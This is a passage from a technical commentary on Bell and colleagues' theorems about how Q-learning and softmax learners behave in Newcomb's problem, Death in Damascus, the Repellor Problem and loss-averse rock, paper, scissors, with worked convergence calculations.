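One step in the published proof of Theorem 11 needs repair. Bell and colleagues define q_π(a | s) on the assumption that the learner follows π after taking action *a*, so the value of the next state is the average of its action values, weighted by π's probabilities. The proof instead uses the *highest* action value in the next state. The two are equal only if π_∞ always takes one of the best actions, which is what Theorem 2 is supposed to prove.

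The difference matters even in an ordinary MDP. Suppose a corridor leads to a room where one action gives a reward of 10 and another gives 0, with γ = 0.9. A learner that always chooses at random in the room gets 5 on average, so entering the corridor is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 under its policy. Q-learning nevertheless converges to 0.9 × 10 = 9, because its update always uses the value of the best next action. The learner's policy never changes and it tries every action infinitely often, so it meets the conditions of Theorem 11 as stated, but its Q-values do not converge to the action values of its policy. Singh and colleagues avoid the problem by using separate symbols for the values of a given policy and the optimal values.

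We can repair the proof by changing its target to q*, the optimal action values in the induced MDP of π_∞. This repair is not in the 2021 paper. Since q* satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, the rest of the proof goes through and shows that the Q-values converge to q*. The learner is greedy in the limit, so π_∞ takes only actions with the highest q* value in each state. This makes π_∞ an optimal policy in the induced MDP, so q_π∞ = q*.

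Arguing in this order proves both accuracy and strong ratifiability for learners that are greedy in the limit, without assuming either. The conclusion of Theorem 2 therefore still holds for Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA. The paper's one-state examples need no correction, because with γ = 0 the next state doesn't enter the calculation.

### Softmax at a fixed temperature

A softmax learner that never lowers its temperature is not greedy in the limit, so Theorem 2 does not cover it. In Newcomb's problem, one can still calculate the only policy on which it can settle. If it settles on taking one box with probability *p*, its Q-values converge to 10*p* for one box and 5 + 10*p* for both. They differ by 5 whatever *p* is. At temperature β, softmax turns that difference into

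p = 1 / (1 + exp(5/β))

The policy's expected reward is 5 + 5*p*, as before.

| Temperature β | Probability of taking one box | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 5.03 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 6.34 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 6.89 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 7.44 |

As the temperature falls to 0, the learner approaches the ratifiable policy of always taking both boxes and earns close to 5. As the temperature rises, it approaches choosing each option with equal probability, which earns 7.5. In this problem, a learner earns more when its choices depend less on its estimates, but its probability of taking one box never exceeds one half.

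Game theorists call a resting point of this kind a quantal response equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player chooses among actions by softmax, using their expected payoffs against what the others do. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) proves that in any game, the resting points at which softmax Q-learners give every action some probability are exactly these equilibria, and that at least one always exists. According to *Beyond Strict Competition* (2023), the equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the temperatures fall to 0, and uniformly random choice as the temperatures grow without limit. The Newcomb learner moves between the same extremes, with the ratifiable policy in place of the Nash equilibrium.

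At low temperatures, the resting point is nearly ratifiable. With two actions and the environment's response held fixed, softmax at temperature β earns at most about 0.28β less on average than the better action. In Newcomb's problem the loss is 5*p*, which is 1.34 at temperature 5 and 0.03 at temperature 1. So a learner that always explores a little still ends up close to the policy that Theorem 2 would allow.

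In problems with several ratifiable policies, the temperature can also affect which one the learner approaches. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) studies pairs of softmax learners in a smooth mathematical model. At any temperature above zero, the players' strategies converge to resting points that generally differ from the Nash equilibria. In some games with several equilibria, their long-run behaviour can change drastically when the temperature crosses a critical value.

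The Coordination Game from the 2021 paper, where the opponent draws his action from the learner's own policy, has such a critical value. If the learner plays *a* with probability *p*, then *a* is better than *b* by 3*p* − 1. Above a temperature of about 0.32, there is only one resting point, and it favours *a*, the action with the higher payoff. At temperature 1, for example, it is *p* = 0.80. Below about 0.32, there are three resting points. At temperature 0.3 they are at about 0.06, 0.19 and 0.999, so a learner can get stuck playing *b* nearly all the time. A learner that starts at a high temperature and cools slowly could avoid this by following the resting point that favours *a* all the way to *p* = 1, but one that starts at a low temperature could still get stuck.

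### When the learner stops exploring

Strong ratifiability requires the learner to find out about the actions it has nearly abandoned. If exploration ends, some Q-values may stay wrong forever. The same limitation affects much more sophisticated learners. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows in several results that an agent that predicts its whole environment comes to estimate correctly the reward from its own behaviour, but not the reward from behaviour it hasn't tried. If the agent underestimates a better policy, it might never follow that policy and so never correct the estimate.

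Bell and colleagues' Theorem 5 covers this case. It still requires greediness, but requires accurate Q-values only for the actions that the learner takes infinitely often. It therefore shows only that if the policy converges, the limit is weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the actions it takes have equal action values.

Suppose that the limit policy takes two actions in the same state with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. From some time on, the learner takes the second action with a probability of at least 0.2 on every visit to that state, so it almost surely takes that action infinitely often. The same is true of the first action. Both Q-values are therefore accurate in the limit. The two actions must be equally valuable, because the learner would eventually drop a worse one, and its probability could not converge to a positive number. This argument doesn't cover actions that the learner stops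 trying.

A learner can then stay with one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that both Q-values start at 0, that the learner breaks ties in favour of one box, and that it explores with probability 1/(*t* + 1)² at step *t*. The probability that it never explores is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × … = 1/2

In that case, the learner's value estimate for taking both boxes stays at 0 forever. Its estimate for taking one box rises towards 10, because the predictor fills the opaque box nearly every time, and its policy converges to the optimal one. If the learner had taken both boxes even once, it would probably have received 15 and switched to taking both, at least for a while.

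The learner keeps taking one box only because it lacks correct information about the value of taking both. If ties were broken the other way, it would probably take both boxes on the first step and get 5 or 15. If it then never tried one box, it would converge to always taking both. Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable, so Theorem 5 doesn't rule out any of them, even the worst. If exploration ends early, the result depends on how the learner happened to start.

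The weaker theorem is still relevant to some learners that people have built, because learners without explicit exploration have done well in practice. Singh and colleagues list several purely greedy systems that were successful at the time, including the world's best backgammon program and systems for controlling elevators and scheduling work on the space shuttle.

Some optimal policies fail even the weaker test. In the earlier example, action 1 always gives 1 more reward than action 2, but the best policy takes action 1 with probability only 101/200. A learner close to that policy takes each action about half the time, so it gets plenty of data on both even without exploring. Its Q-values will differ by 1, so it will abandon action 2. If it settles at all, it will settle on always taking action 1 or, if it has stopped exploring, perhaps on always taking action 2. Both policies get far less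 reward than the best one.

### The reach of the result

Under Theorem 2, a policy must be strongly ratifiable to be a limit. But a policy can be strongly ratifiable without any learner ever converging to it, and some learners never converge in some problems. When several policies are ratifiable, as in the Coordination Game, the theorem doesn't determine which one the learner will reach.

A ratifiable policy can also be optimal. In rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who knows the learner's policy, the optimal policy is to mix all three moves equally, and Bell and colleagues mention that some value-based learners find it. The theorem rules out convergence to the best policy only where that policy is not ratifiable, as in Newcomb's problem.

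The assumption that exploration fades is essential. In the example with the optimum at 101/200, the gap between the two Q-values is 1 under every policy, so a softmax learner at a fixed temperature β can settle only at *p* = 1/(1 + exp(−1/β)). At temperature 50 this is 0.505, almost exactly the optimum. At temperature 1 it is 0.73, with an expected reward of about −4.6, and at temperature 0.1 the expected reward is about −24. Following the usual advice to lower the temperature would make this learner steadily worse. Choosing a good temperature would be hard, however, because it depends on how the environment responds, which the learner does not know.

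Exploring at a constant rate can also change which actions are best in an ordinary MDP. Singh and colleagues give a three-state example in which one action is worth 75.8 and another 74.9 if the learner never explores. If half of its actions are exploratory, the values become 58.6 and 58.8. The second action is then better because the first leads to a state where exploring greatly reduces the reward. They prove that SARSA, with a fixed exploration rule that depends only on how the Q-values rank the actions, converges to the best policy among those that explore in that way. In Newcomb's problem, the only policy that an ε-greedy learner can settle on if it always explores with probability 0.1 is to take one box with probability 0.1, which has an expected reward of 5.5.

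Both theorems also assume that the learner estimates the value of each action. Bell and colleagues leave other kinds of learner, such as those that adjust the policy directly or build a model of the environment, to later work. An agent that compares whole policies takes the predictor's response into account. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built such an agent and tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. It took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, which is optimal for those amounts. However, Aryal and colleagues had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

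## When the policy never settles

Every continuous NDP has a strongly ratifiable policy, and a learner that is greedy in the limit and never stops exploring can converge only to such a policy. It may still fail to converge, either because it cannot play the ratifiable policy or because it can play it but keeps moving away from it.

### A choice rule that cannot mix

In Death in Damascus, only the even mixture is strongly ratifiable. An ε-greedy learner plays that mixture only if ε is one half, in which case it ignores its estimates. As ε falls to 0, the only policies it could converge to are "always Aleppo" and "always Damascus", and neither is ratifiable. Bell and colleagues conclude that an ε-greedy learner that explores infinitely often cannot converge to any policy in this problem.

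Suppose ε is 0.1 and Aleppo has the higher Q-value. The man goes to Aleppo nine times in ten, and so does Death, so Aleppo is worth 1 on average and Damascus 9. The Q-value for Aleppo falls and the one for Damascus rises until Damascus has the higher value. Death then favours Damascus, and the process reverses. Reducing ε to 0.01 only widens the gap, since the favoured city is then worth 0.1 on average and the other 9.9.

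The difficulty comes from how the learner chooses. An agent that compares whole policies can find the mixture, and Aryal and colleagues report that their agent does so when it knows the payoffs in advance. A softmax learner can also play the mixture.

### Cooling slowly enough

Bell and colleagues tested softmax on the asymmetric version of the problem, in which meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5 and the only ratifiable policy is to go there with probability 2/3. They chose this version because any softmax learner mixes almost evenly at a high temperature. In the symmetric problem, where the ratifiable policy is an even mix, they couldn't have told whether the learner had found that policy or its temperature was still too high for it to favor either city.

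For a learner to choose Aleppo with probability 2/3 at temperature β, its Q-value for Aleppo must exceed its Q-value for Damascus by β ln 2. This gap is 0.69 at temperature 1 but only 0.0069 at temperature 0.01, so a learner at a lower temperature needs much more precise estimates.

In the experiment, the temperature at step *n* was *n*^(−α), so a larger α meant faster cooling. Each run lasted 5,000 steps. Bell and colleagues did 20,000 runs for each α that was a multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55. They counted a run as converged if its final Q-value for Aleppo was at least 5.5. This threshold lies between Aleppo's value under the ratifiable policy, which is 6.67, and its value to a man who always goes there, which is 5.

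The learner converged reliably if it cooled slowly enough. The curve of convergence probability against α also had a kink at α = 0.5. Bell and colleagues do not think the kink is an artefact, because it appeared consistently in graphs of this kind.

The threshold can miss late failures, because a Q-value that averages all past rewards changes slowly. If a learner mixed correctly for the first 2,500 steps and then went to Aleppo every time, its Q-value for Aleppo would end at about 5.7, and the run would count as converged. The experiment therefore mainly detects learners that fail early.

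A learner whose Q-values are averages of past rewards can go wrong early. Suppose the man meets Death on his first visit to Damascus, so that the Q-value for Damascus is 0. The reward in Aleppo is never less than 5, so its Q-value is at least 5. At step *n*, the probability that he tries Damascus again is at most exp(−5*n*^α). At step 10, this bound is about 1 in 540 for α = 0.1 and 1 in 7 million for α = 0.5. For any α above 0, these probabilities have a finite sum, so there is a positive chance that he never returns to Damascus. In that case, he goes to Aleppo forever and gets 5 each time, although he would now get 10 in Damascus. His policy is then only weakly ratifiable.

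Learners can fail in the same way in ordinary bandit problems, where the rewards don't depend on the policy. In *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017) study a problem in which one action always gives a reward of 1/2 and a better one gives either 0 or 1. If the temperature is below 1/(2 ln *t*) at every step *t*, a softmax learner may never try the better action again after a few early zeros, so its expected loss grows in proportion to the number of steps. A temperature of *n*^(−α) eventually falls below that limit for every α above 0.

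Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues attribute the problem to softmax ignoring how uncertain each estimate is. Choosing by softmax is equivalent to adding random noise, scaled by the temperature, to each Q-value and taking the action with the highest total. They instead scale each action's noise by 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of times the learner has tried that action. Actions with only a few trials then get more noise, which gives them a better chance of being tried again. They prove that this works well without advance knowledge of the gap between the actions or the length of the run, but only for rewards drawn from fixed distributions.

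### A possible explanation of the kink

Bell and colleagues do not explain the kink. It may arise because the error of an average, like the temperature, shrinks as a power of *n*, namely *n*^(−1/2). If the temperature falls faster than that, the random error in the Q-values becomes large compared with the temperature, and softmax turns it into near-certain choices.

We can estimate the size of this effect for a man who plays the 2/3 mixture throughout. Rewards in Aleppo then have a standard deviation of about 2.4 and rewards in Damascus one of about 4.7. After *n* steps, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 8.66/√*n*. Dividing by the temperature gives 8.66 · *n*^(α − 1/2):

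| α | Typical error as a multiple of the temperature, step 5,000 | Same, step 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 0.7 | 48 | 119 |

Softmax multiplies the odds between two actions by *e* for each unit in this table, so at step 5,000 an error of typical size would change the odds by a factor of 5 if α = 0.3 but nearly 6,000 if α = 0.5.

This calculation ignores Death's response, which works against the error. If the man overestimates Aleppo, he goes there more often, Death does too, and the average for Aleppo falls. The correction is stronger at lower temperatures, because a given error then changes the policy more. A rough calculation that includes Death's response suggests that, near the mixture, the error shrinks relative to the temperature for every α below 1. Random error therefore probably wouldn't drive a learner away from the mixture at α = 0.6 once it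 had got there. But the correction works only while the man keeps visiting both cities, so an early error could still leave him stuck in Aleppo. If random error does cause the kink, it probably does so early on.

A threshold of 1 also appears in a result about a player with more information. Faure and Benaïm (2011), in *Consistency of vanishingly smooth fictitious play*, study a player who sees every move of the opponent and uses softmax on the payoffs each action would have earned against those moves. They prove that if the temperature falls no faster than *n*^(−ν) for some ν below 1, the player has no regret in the long run, meaning that its average payoff is at least as high as the best single action would have earned against the opponent's overall frequencies.

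At a temperature of 1/*n*, the guarantee can fail. In their example, the player gets 1 for matching the opponent's coin and 0 otherwise, and the opponent alternates between heads and tails. Each move changes the recorded frequencies by about 1/*n*, so at this temperature the player reacts strongly to single moves, and in the wrong direction. The player's chance of matching approaches 0.42 on odd rounds and 0.34 on even ones, although always playing heads would match half the time. A player who sees the opponent's moves never has to try an action to learn its value, so they can't get stuck the way the man in Aleppo can. However, having no regret doesn't imply that the policy converges.

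### The Repellor Problem

In the asymmetric problem, a learner can settle if it cools slowly enough. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem to show that slow cooling is not always sufficient. It is a bandit NDP with three actions, a_1, a_2 and a_3, whose expected rewards are

q(a_i) = π(a_{i+1}) + K(π) · π(a_i)

where a_4 means a_1. The factor K(π) is

K(π) = 4 · 13³ · (π(a_1) − 1/4)(π(a_2) − 1/4)(π(a_3) − 1/4)

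if every action has a probability of at least 1/4, and 0 otherwise. The actual rewards are random, so that no two Q-values are ever exactly equal.

The first term gives an action a higher value when the learner often plays the next action in the cycle. For example, it favours a_3 if the learner mostly plays a_1. The second term favours actions the learner plays more often, but only if the policy is close to an even mixture. At the even mixture, each bracket in K(π) is 1/12 and K is about 5.1, so each action is worth 1/3 + 5.1/3, or about 2.03. K falls continuously to 0 as any probability falls to 1/4, so the NDP is continuous and must have a ratifiable policy.

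The even mixture is ratifiable because all three actions have the same value there, and no other policy is ratifiable. The first case is a policy that gives some action a probability of at most 1/4, so that K = 0 and each action's value is the probability of the next action in the cycle. If the policy takes all three actions, their values must be equal, so all three probabilities are 1/3, which contradicts the assumption. If it never takes one of them, the action before that one in the cycle is worth 0 while some other action is worth more, so a ratifiable policy would not take that action either. The same reasoning rules out the third action, which is impossible because a policy must take some action.

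Now suppose every probability is above 1/4, so K is positive. The policy takes all three actions, so it is again ratifiable only if their values are equal. Suppose the probabilities are not all the same, and let a_1 be the most probable action, or one of the most probable if there is a tie. If a_2 is at least as probable as a_3, both terms are at least as large for a_1 as for a_2, and one is larger, so a_1 is better than a_2. If a_3 is more probable than a_2, the same comparison shows a_3 is better than a_2. The values are unequal in both cases, so the policy isn't ratifiable.

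The even mixture is also the optimal policy, although Bell and colleagues don't discuss this. It earns about 2.03 on average, whereas a policy that gives any action a probability of 1/4 or less earns at most 1/3. So, unlike in Newcomb's problem, the best policy is ratifiable and a softmax agent can play it.

### Why learning pushes the policy away

Suppose the learner plays a_1 with probability 0.34 and the other two actions with probability 0.33 each. K is then about 5.06, and the three actions are worth about 2.05, 2.00 and 2.01. The action the learner plays slightly too often is the best one, so its Q-value tends to rise relative to the others and the learner plays it even more. In Death in Damascus, by contrast, playing an action too often makes it worse, so the learner goes back to playing it less.

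The temperature determines how fast the policy moves away from the even mixture. Near that mixture, at temperature β, a small difference between two actions' Q-values produces a difference between their probabilities that is about 1/(3β) times as large, or about 33 times as large when β is 0.01. At a high enough temperature, the policy responds so weakly that the averaging of past rewards pulls the Q-values back together. A standard stability calculation, which is not in the 2021 paper, puts the critical temperature at about 1.5. A softmax learner could settle on the even mixture if it stayed above this temperature, but cooling below it makes the mixture unstable.

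Theorem 6 of the 2021 paper states that a learner's policy in the Repellor Problem almost surely does not converge if three conditions hold. First, the learner explores infinitely often. Second, it uses the same learning rate for every action at any given time. Third, if the probabilities of two actions both converge to positive values, the difference between the probabilities, divided by the difference between the Q-values, tends to infinity. Softmax meets the third condition if its temperature falls to 0.

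The proof starts from the ratifiability theorem, which rules out every limit except the even mixture. The rest of the argument shows that the learner cannot converge to the even mixture either:

1. Suppose the policy did converge to the even mixture. All three Q-values would then have to approach the same number. Let X be the sum of the differences between them, taken over the three pairs of actions, so X would have to approach 0.
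2. Let *d* be the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities. If each probability is at least 1/4 + 1/13, K is at least 4, which is the reason for the factor 4 · 13³. The most probable action is then better than the least probable one by at least 4*d* − *d* = 3*d*. In each of the other two pairs, the more probable action may be worse, but by no more than *d*.
3. New rewards therefore push X up by at least 3*d* − *d* − *d* = *d*, multiplied by the learning rate. Averaging pulls the Q-values together and reduces X by X times the learning rate. As the temperature falls, *d* becomes much larger than X, so X grows on average whenever it is small.
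4. Random variation in the rewards could still bring X to 0 by chance. A separate lemma shows that this has probability 0.

Only one action's Q-value changes at each step, so the average changes near the even mixture are about a third as large as in step 3. X still grows on average.

The lemma applies to any random quantity X that takes steps of size at most about 1/*t* and, whenever it is small, keeps varying and does not fall on average. Because the steps shrink, the total random variation after step *t* is typically only about 1/√*t*. Leaving out constants, the variation between steps 256 and 65,536 is about 1/16, and the total variation after that is about 1/256. Even if X is close to 0 at step 256, it may well be far above 1/256 by step 65,536. Since X doesn't fall on average, it is then very unlikely to return to 0.

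The proof divides time into such stretches, each ending at the square of the step at which it began. In every late enough stretch, X has at least a 2/5 chance of escaping in this way or growing too large for the lemma's conditions to apply, so one or the other almost surely happens infinitely often. The chance that X falls to 0 after escaping in the *n*th stretch is at most 1/4^*n*. These chances have a finite sum, so X almost surely doesn't converge to 0.

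The theorem doesn't describe where the policy goes instead. Far from the even mixture, only the first term remains, so when the learner mostly plays a_1, the best action is a_3. Once it mostly plays a_3, the best action is a_2, and once it mostly plays a_2, the best action is a_1 again.

### Rock, paper, scissors with costly losses

The Repellor Problem is artificial, but Bell and colleagues believe that softmax also fails to converge in a much simpler game. In loss-averse rock, paper, scissors, the learner gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss, and the opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the learner. The value of rock, for example, is

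q(rock) = π(scissors) − 10 · π(paper)

The only ratifiable policy is again the even mixture. It earns −3 on average, the lowest of any policy, because it wins, draws and loses equally often. A learner that always plays rock always draws and earns 0, the highest possible average. But its policy isn't ratifiable, since playing paper would then earn 1 every time.

The even mixture seems to be unstable. Suppose the learner plays rock with probability 0.34 and the other two moves with probability 0.33 each. Paper is then worth −2.96, rock −2.97 and scissors −3.07. Paper is best, but rock is also better than the average of −3, because playing it more often leads to more draws, which are better than average in this game. The learner therefore shifts towards both paper and rock. Its most likely move changes from rock to paper and then to scissors, while the mixture becomes more and more uneven.

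If the payoff for a loss were −1, as in the ordinary game, rock's value in this example would be exactly 0, equal to the average. The same drift would then carry the policy around the even mixture without pushing it outwards, and averaging could bring it closer to the mixture. This fits Bell and colleagues' remark that some value-based learners find the even mixture in ordinary rock, paper, scissors.

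Bell and colleagues conjecture that softmax learners that cool slowly do not converge in the loss-averse game. They report that five plotted runs support this, using Q-values that average past rewards and a temperature of 1/ln *t* at step *t*. The stability calculation used for the Repellor Problem gives a critical temperature of 1.5 here, and 1/ln *t* is below that from the second step on. But Bell and colleagues could not prove the conjecture, and five finite runs cannot rule out very slow convergence. The stability calculation is not a proof either, because it ignores the randomness of the rewards.

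Game theorists have proved a similar result for players who know the payoffs. *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2009) studies a large population whose members meet at random, so each player in effect faces an opponent drawn from the same mixture of strategies. In one version of rock, paper, scissors, a win scores 1 and a loss scores −2 or −3, depending on the moves. The game's only equilibrium is a mixture of all three moves. If the players choose best replies to the record of past play, their beliefs move away from this equilibrium and approach a triangular cycle around it. In another version, where a win scores 2 or 3 and a loss scores −1, their beliefs converge to the equilibrium.

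The triangle is a relative of Shapley's cycle. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives an efficient procedure for testing whether a proposed cycle of moves is stable, meaning that learning that starts near it will keep following it. The paper considers two learning processes, a continuous-time version of fictitious play and the replicator dynamic, in which players shift smoothly towards actions with above-average payoffs. A cycle is stable under one process exactly when it is stable under the other, which suggests that such cycling doesn't depend on abrupt choices. Unlike the softmax learners in the conjecture, however, neither process estimates values from its own random rewards.

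## How often each action is taken when the policy keeps changing

A learner whose policy never settles may still take each action a steady share of the time. In Death in Damascus, for example, an ε-greedy learner that never stops exploring keeps switching between the two cities but may well visit each half the time in the long run. Bell and colleagues asked which long-run shares are possible.

Let F_t(a) be the share of the first *t* steps on which the learner took action *a*. If F_t(a) tends to a limit f(a) for every action, the numbers f(a) are the limit action frequencies. By the law of large numbers, the difference between F_t(a) and the average probability that the learner's policies gave to *a* over those *t* steps tends to 0 as *t* grows. The frequencies are therefore averages over all the policies the learner has had, and don't show which policy it had at which step.

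Bell and colleagues' results cover bandit problems with γ = 0 and learners that take an action with the highest Q-value with probability at least 1 − ε_t, where ε_t tends to 0. An ε-greedy learner whose exploration fades meets this condition, and at almost every step its policy is close to one that always takes the same action. The results don't cover a softmax learner that settles on going to Aleppo with probability 2/3.

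Let π_a be the policy of always taking action *a*, and let q_a(b) be the value of action *b* when the environment responds to π_a. Then q_a(a) is what the learner earns by always taking *a*. In Newcomb's problem, always taking one box earns 10, and departing from that policy once to take both earns 15. Always taking both boxes earns 5, and departing once to take only one earns 0.

### Three conditions on the frequencies

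Theorem 7 of the 2021 paper states that all actions with positive limit frequency earn the same when the learner always takes them:

if f(a) > 0 and f(b) > 0, then q_a(a) = q_b(b)

Suppose the learner takes action *a* in a tenth of its steps in the long run. The share of steps spent exploring tends to 0, so nearly all of its trials of *a* come from times when its policy was close to π_a. The Q-value of *a* is an average of the rewards from its trials, so it tends to q_a(a). If *b* also has positive frequency, its Q-value tends to q_b(b). These two limits must be equal, because otherwise the learner would eventually take the action with the lower Q-value only to explore, and that action's frequency would fall to 0.

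In a continuous NDP, the learner's average reward must then tend to this common value. At almost every step, its policy is close to π_a for some action *a* that it takes with positive frequency, and all of these policies have the same expected reward. The learner therefore gains nothing in the long run by dividing its time among several actions.

Theorem 8 adds an instability condition. If at least two actions have positive frequency, then for each such action *a*,

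q_a(a′) ≥ q_a(a) for some action a′ other than *a*

The printed theorem leaves out "other than *a*". Without those words it would be trivially true, since a′ could be *a* itself, but the proof uses a different action. If every alternative were strictly worse than *a* under π_a, then each time the learner switched to *a*, exploration would tend to confirm that the other actions were worse, so there would be some positive minimum chance that it never switched away again. Since the learner switches to *a* infinitely often, it would eventually stay with *a* permanently, and no other action could have positive frequency. Bell and colleagues say it is easy to see that this minimum chance exists, but they do not prove it.

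A symmetric coordination game shows what Theorem 8 adds to Theorem 7. The learner gets a reward of 1 for matching an opponent who draws from the same policy, and 0 otherwise. Always taking *a* and always taking *b* both give a reward of 1, so Theorem 7 alone would allow the learner to divide its time between them. But while the learner mostly takes *a*, trying *b* almost always gives 0. Theorem 8 therefore rules out any division, and if the frequencies settle, the learner takes one action nearly all the time.

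Theorem 9 concerns the actions whose frequency is 0 although the learner tries them infinitely often. Let U be the common value from Theorem 7, and let a′ be an action with frequency 0. Suppose also that nearly all the exploratory trials of a′ happen while the policy is close to π_a for some action *a* with positive frequency. Then at least one of these must hold:

q_a(a′) ≤ U for some action *a* with positive frequency, or q_a′(a′) < U

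On average, a′ yields at most U when the learner explores it from one of its usual policies, or less than U once it becomes the usual policy. Otherwise, the Q-value of a′ would tend to an average of numbers that are at least U, and generally above it, so the learner would take a′ more often.

The condition on exploration is necessary because the learner might otherwise try a′ mainly during rare periods when it does badly.

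In the asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, a man who always goes to Aleppo earns 5, and one who always goes to Damascus earns 0. Theorem 7 rules out any limit frequencies that divide his trips between the cities, including 2/3 and 1/3, the probabilities in the ratifiable policy. Theorem 9 also rules out going to Damascus nearly all the time, since he would then earn 10 when he explored Aleppo, and would still earn 5 if he always went there. If the frequencies settle, he must therefore go to Aleppo nearly all the time and earn 5, less than the 6.67 he could earn by mixing.

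### A learner that mostly takes one box

The convergence theorem implies that a learner that keeps exploring and is greedy in the limit cannot converge to taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Such a learner may still take one box almost all the time. Bell and colleagues do not work through this case, but a short calculation shows how it can happen.

Take an ε-greedy learner with a small ε and a learning rate of 0.1. Suppose its Q-value is 10 for one box and 9.8 for both. It normally takes one box, and the predictor expects this, so one box pays 10 and its Q-value does not change. Eventually the learner explores:

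1. It takes both boxes while the predictor still expects one, and gets 15. The Q-value for both boxes rises to 0.9 × 9.8 + 0.1 × 15 = 10.32.
2. Taking both boxes now has the higher Q-value, so it becomes the learner's policy. The predictor reads the new policy and leaves the opaque box empty.
3. The learner takes both boxes and gets 5. The Q-value for both falls to 0.9 × 10.32 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.79.
4. One box has the higher Q-value again, and the learner returns to it until it next explores.

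As this repeats, the Q-value for both boxes eventually alternates between about 9.74 and 10.26, on either side of 10. After each exploratory step, the learner switches to taking both boxes for one more step, so with ε = 0.01 it takes both on about 2% of steps and one box on the other 98%. This switching keeps its policy from ever converging, but it earns about 9.9 on average.

The same cycle is possible if exploration fades and the Q-values average all past rewards. The average for two-boxing then stays near 10 if half the trials pay 15 and half pay 5. The learner would two-box about twice as often as it explores, so the share of steps spent two-boxing would go to 0. One-boxing would have a limit frequency of 1, and the average reward would approach 10, the reward of the optimal policy. Theorem 9 permits this because two-boxing pays 15 when explored, which is more than 10, but only 5 once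 it becomes the policy.

Different initial Q-values can lead to the opposite result. Suppose they are 4 for taking one box and 6 for taking both. The learner takes both boxes and usually gets 5, so the Q-value of two-boxing falls towards 5 but stays above 4. When the learner explores by taking one box, the predictor expects it to take both, so the one box usually pays 0 and the Q-value of one-boxing drops to 3.6. Two-boxing therefore keeps the higher Q-value. Theorem 9 also permits this outcome, because one-boxing looks worse when the learner explores it.

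A high initial Q-value for one-boxing can prevent this. If the Q-values start at 8 for one-boxing and 9 for two-boxing, three payments of 5 for two-boxing lower its Q-value to 7.92. The learner then switches to one-boxing before it has learned how little one-boxing pays when the predictor expects two-boxing.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, the economists Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) find the same cycle in two ε-greedy Q-learners that play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. Each player has $2 and can put it in a pool, which grows by a factor *g* between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. Keeping the money pays more whatever the other player does. In simulations, the learners settled into keeping their money when *g* was low, but when *g* was high they contributed most of the time, with irregular spells of keeping their money. The learners had no memory of earlier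 moves beyond their Q-values, so these spells were not retaliation.

If *g* is 4/3, multiplying the payoffs by 7.5 and subtracting 10 gives the amounts in Newcomb's problem, where contributing corresponds to taking one box. Banchio and Mantegazza analyse a smooth version of the learning process, which approximates the real one when the learning steps are small and frequent. They assume both players start with the same Q-values, so in this version their policies always match. This assumption is unnecessary in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor draws his forecast from the learner's own policy.

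Their formulas then give the following results for Newcomb's problem with γ = 0:

| Probability of exploring | Share of time that one-boxing has the higher Q-value | Average reward | Average reward if two-boxing stays ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 9.90 | 5.05 |
| 0.05 | 94% | 9.47 | 5.25 |
| 0.10 | 83% | 8.82 | 5.50 |

An ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 can settle on only one policy, which earns 5.5, but it may earn 8.8 if it never settles. Which reward it gets depends on its initial Q-values. Above an exploration probability of about 0.146, the cycle disappears and the learner settles on two-boxing whatever its initial Q-values.

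According to Banchio and Mantegazza, the cycle depends on how slowly the learner corrects its estimate for an action it rarely takes. While the Newcomb learner is taking both boxes, it hardly ever tries one box, so its Q-value for one box stays near 10 even though one box would now pay 0. Banchio and Mantegazza show that learners which update every action's estimate at the same speed avoid such cycles. If the Newcomb learner also received data after every step on what the other choice would have paid, its estimates would reflect that taking both always pays 5 more. It would then take both boxes and earn about 5, which is less than it earns without that data.

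The argument that the learner keeps returning to one-boxing is heuristic, because Banchio and Mantegazza's result concerns the smooth equations, which leave out chance. For a real learner with a fixed learning rate, seven payments of 0 in a row would reduce the Q-value for one-boxing from 10 to 4.8. Two-boxing never pays less than 5, so the learner could then favor it for a very long time. With ε = 0.01 such a run is extremely unlikely in any short period, but it will happen over an unlimited number of steps.

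*Learned Collusion* (2023) simulates two separate learners over 10,000 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. At some exploration and learning rates, the players escaped mutual defection fairly often, but their cooperation soon broke down. Disorganised phases lasted long enough to lower their Q-values, and the players then fell back into long periods of defection. A learner and a predictor who reads its policy can't lose coordination in this way, so the Newcomb cycle is probably more durable.

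### Half the time in each city

In the original Death in Damascus, an ε-greedy learner does far worse than its action frequencies suggest. A man who always goes to the same city earns 0, but would earn 10 by going to the other. Theorems 7 and 8 therefore both allow him to divide his time between the cities. Since the cities have identical payoffs, we should expect him to spend half his time in each.

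How long he favours each city depends on the learning rate. Suppose it is 0.1 and both Q-values have fallen to about 0.2. If he usually goes to Damascus but escapes Death once by exploring Aleppo, the Q-value for Aleppo rises to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.18. Unless something unusual happens, he then meets Death in Aleppo for 17 days before its Q-value falls below 0.2 and he returns to Damascus.

At any moment, he goes to one city with probability 1 − ε and to the other with probability ε, and so does Death. His expected reward is

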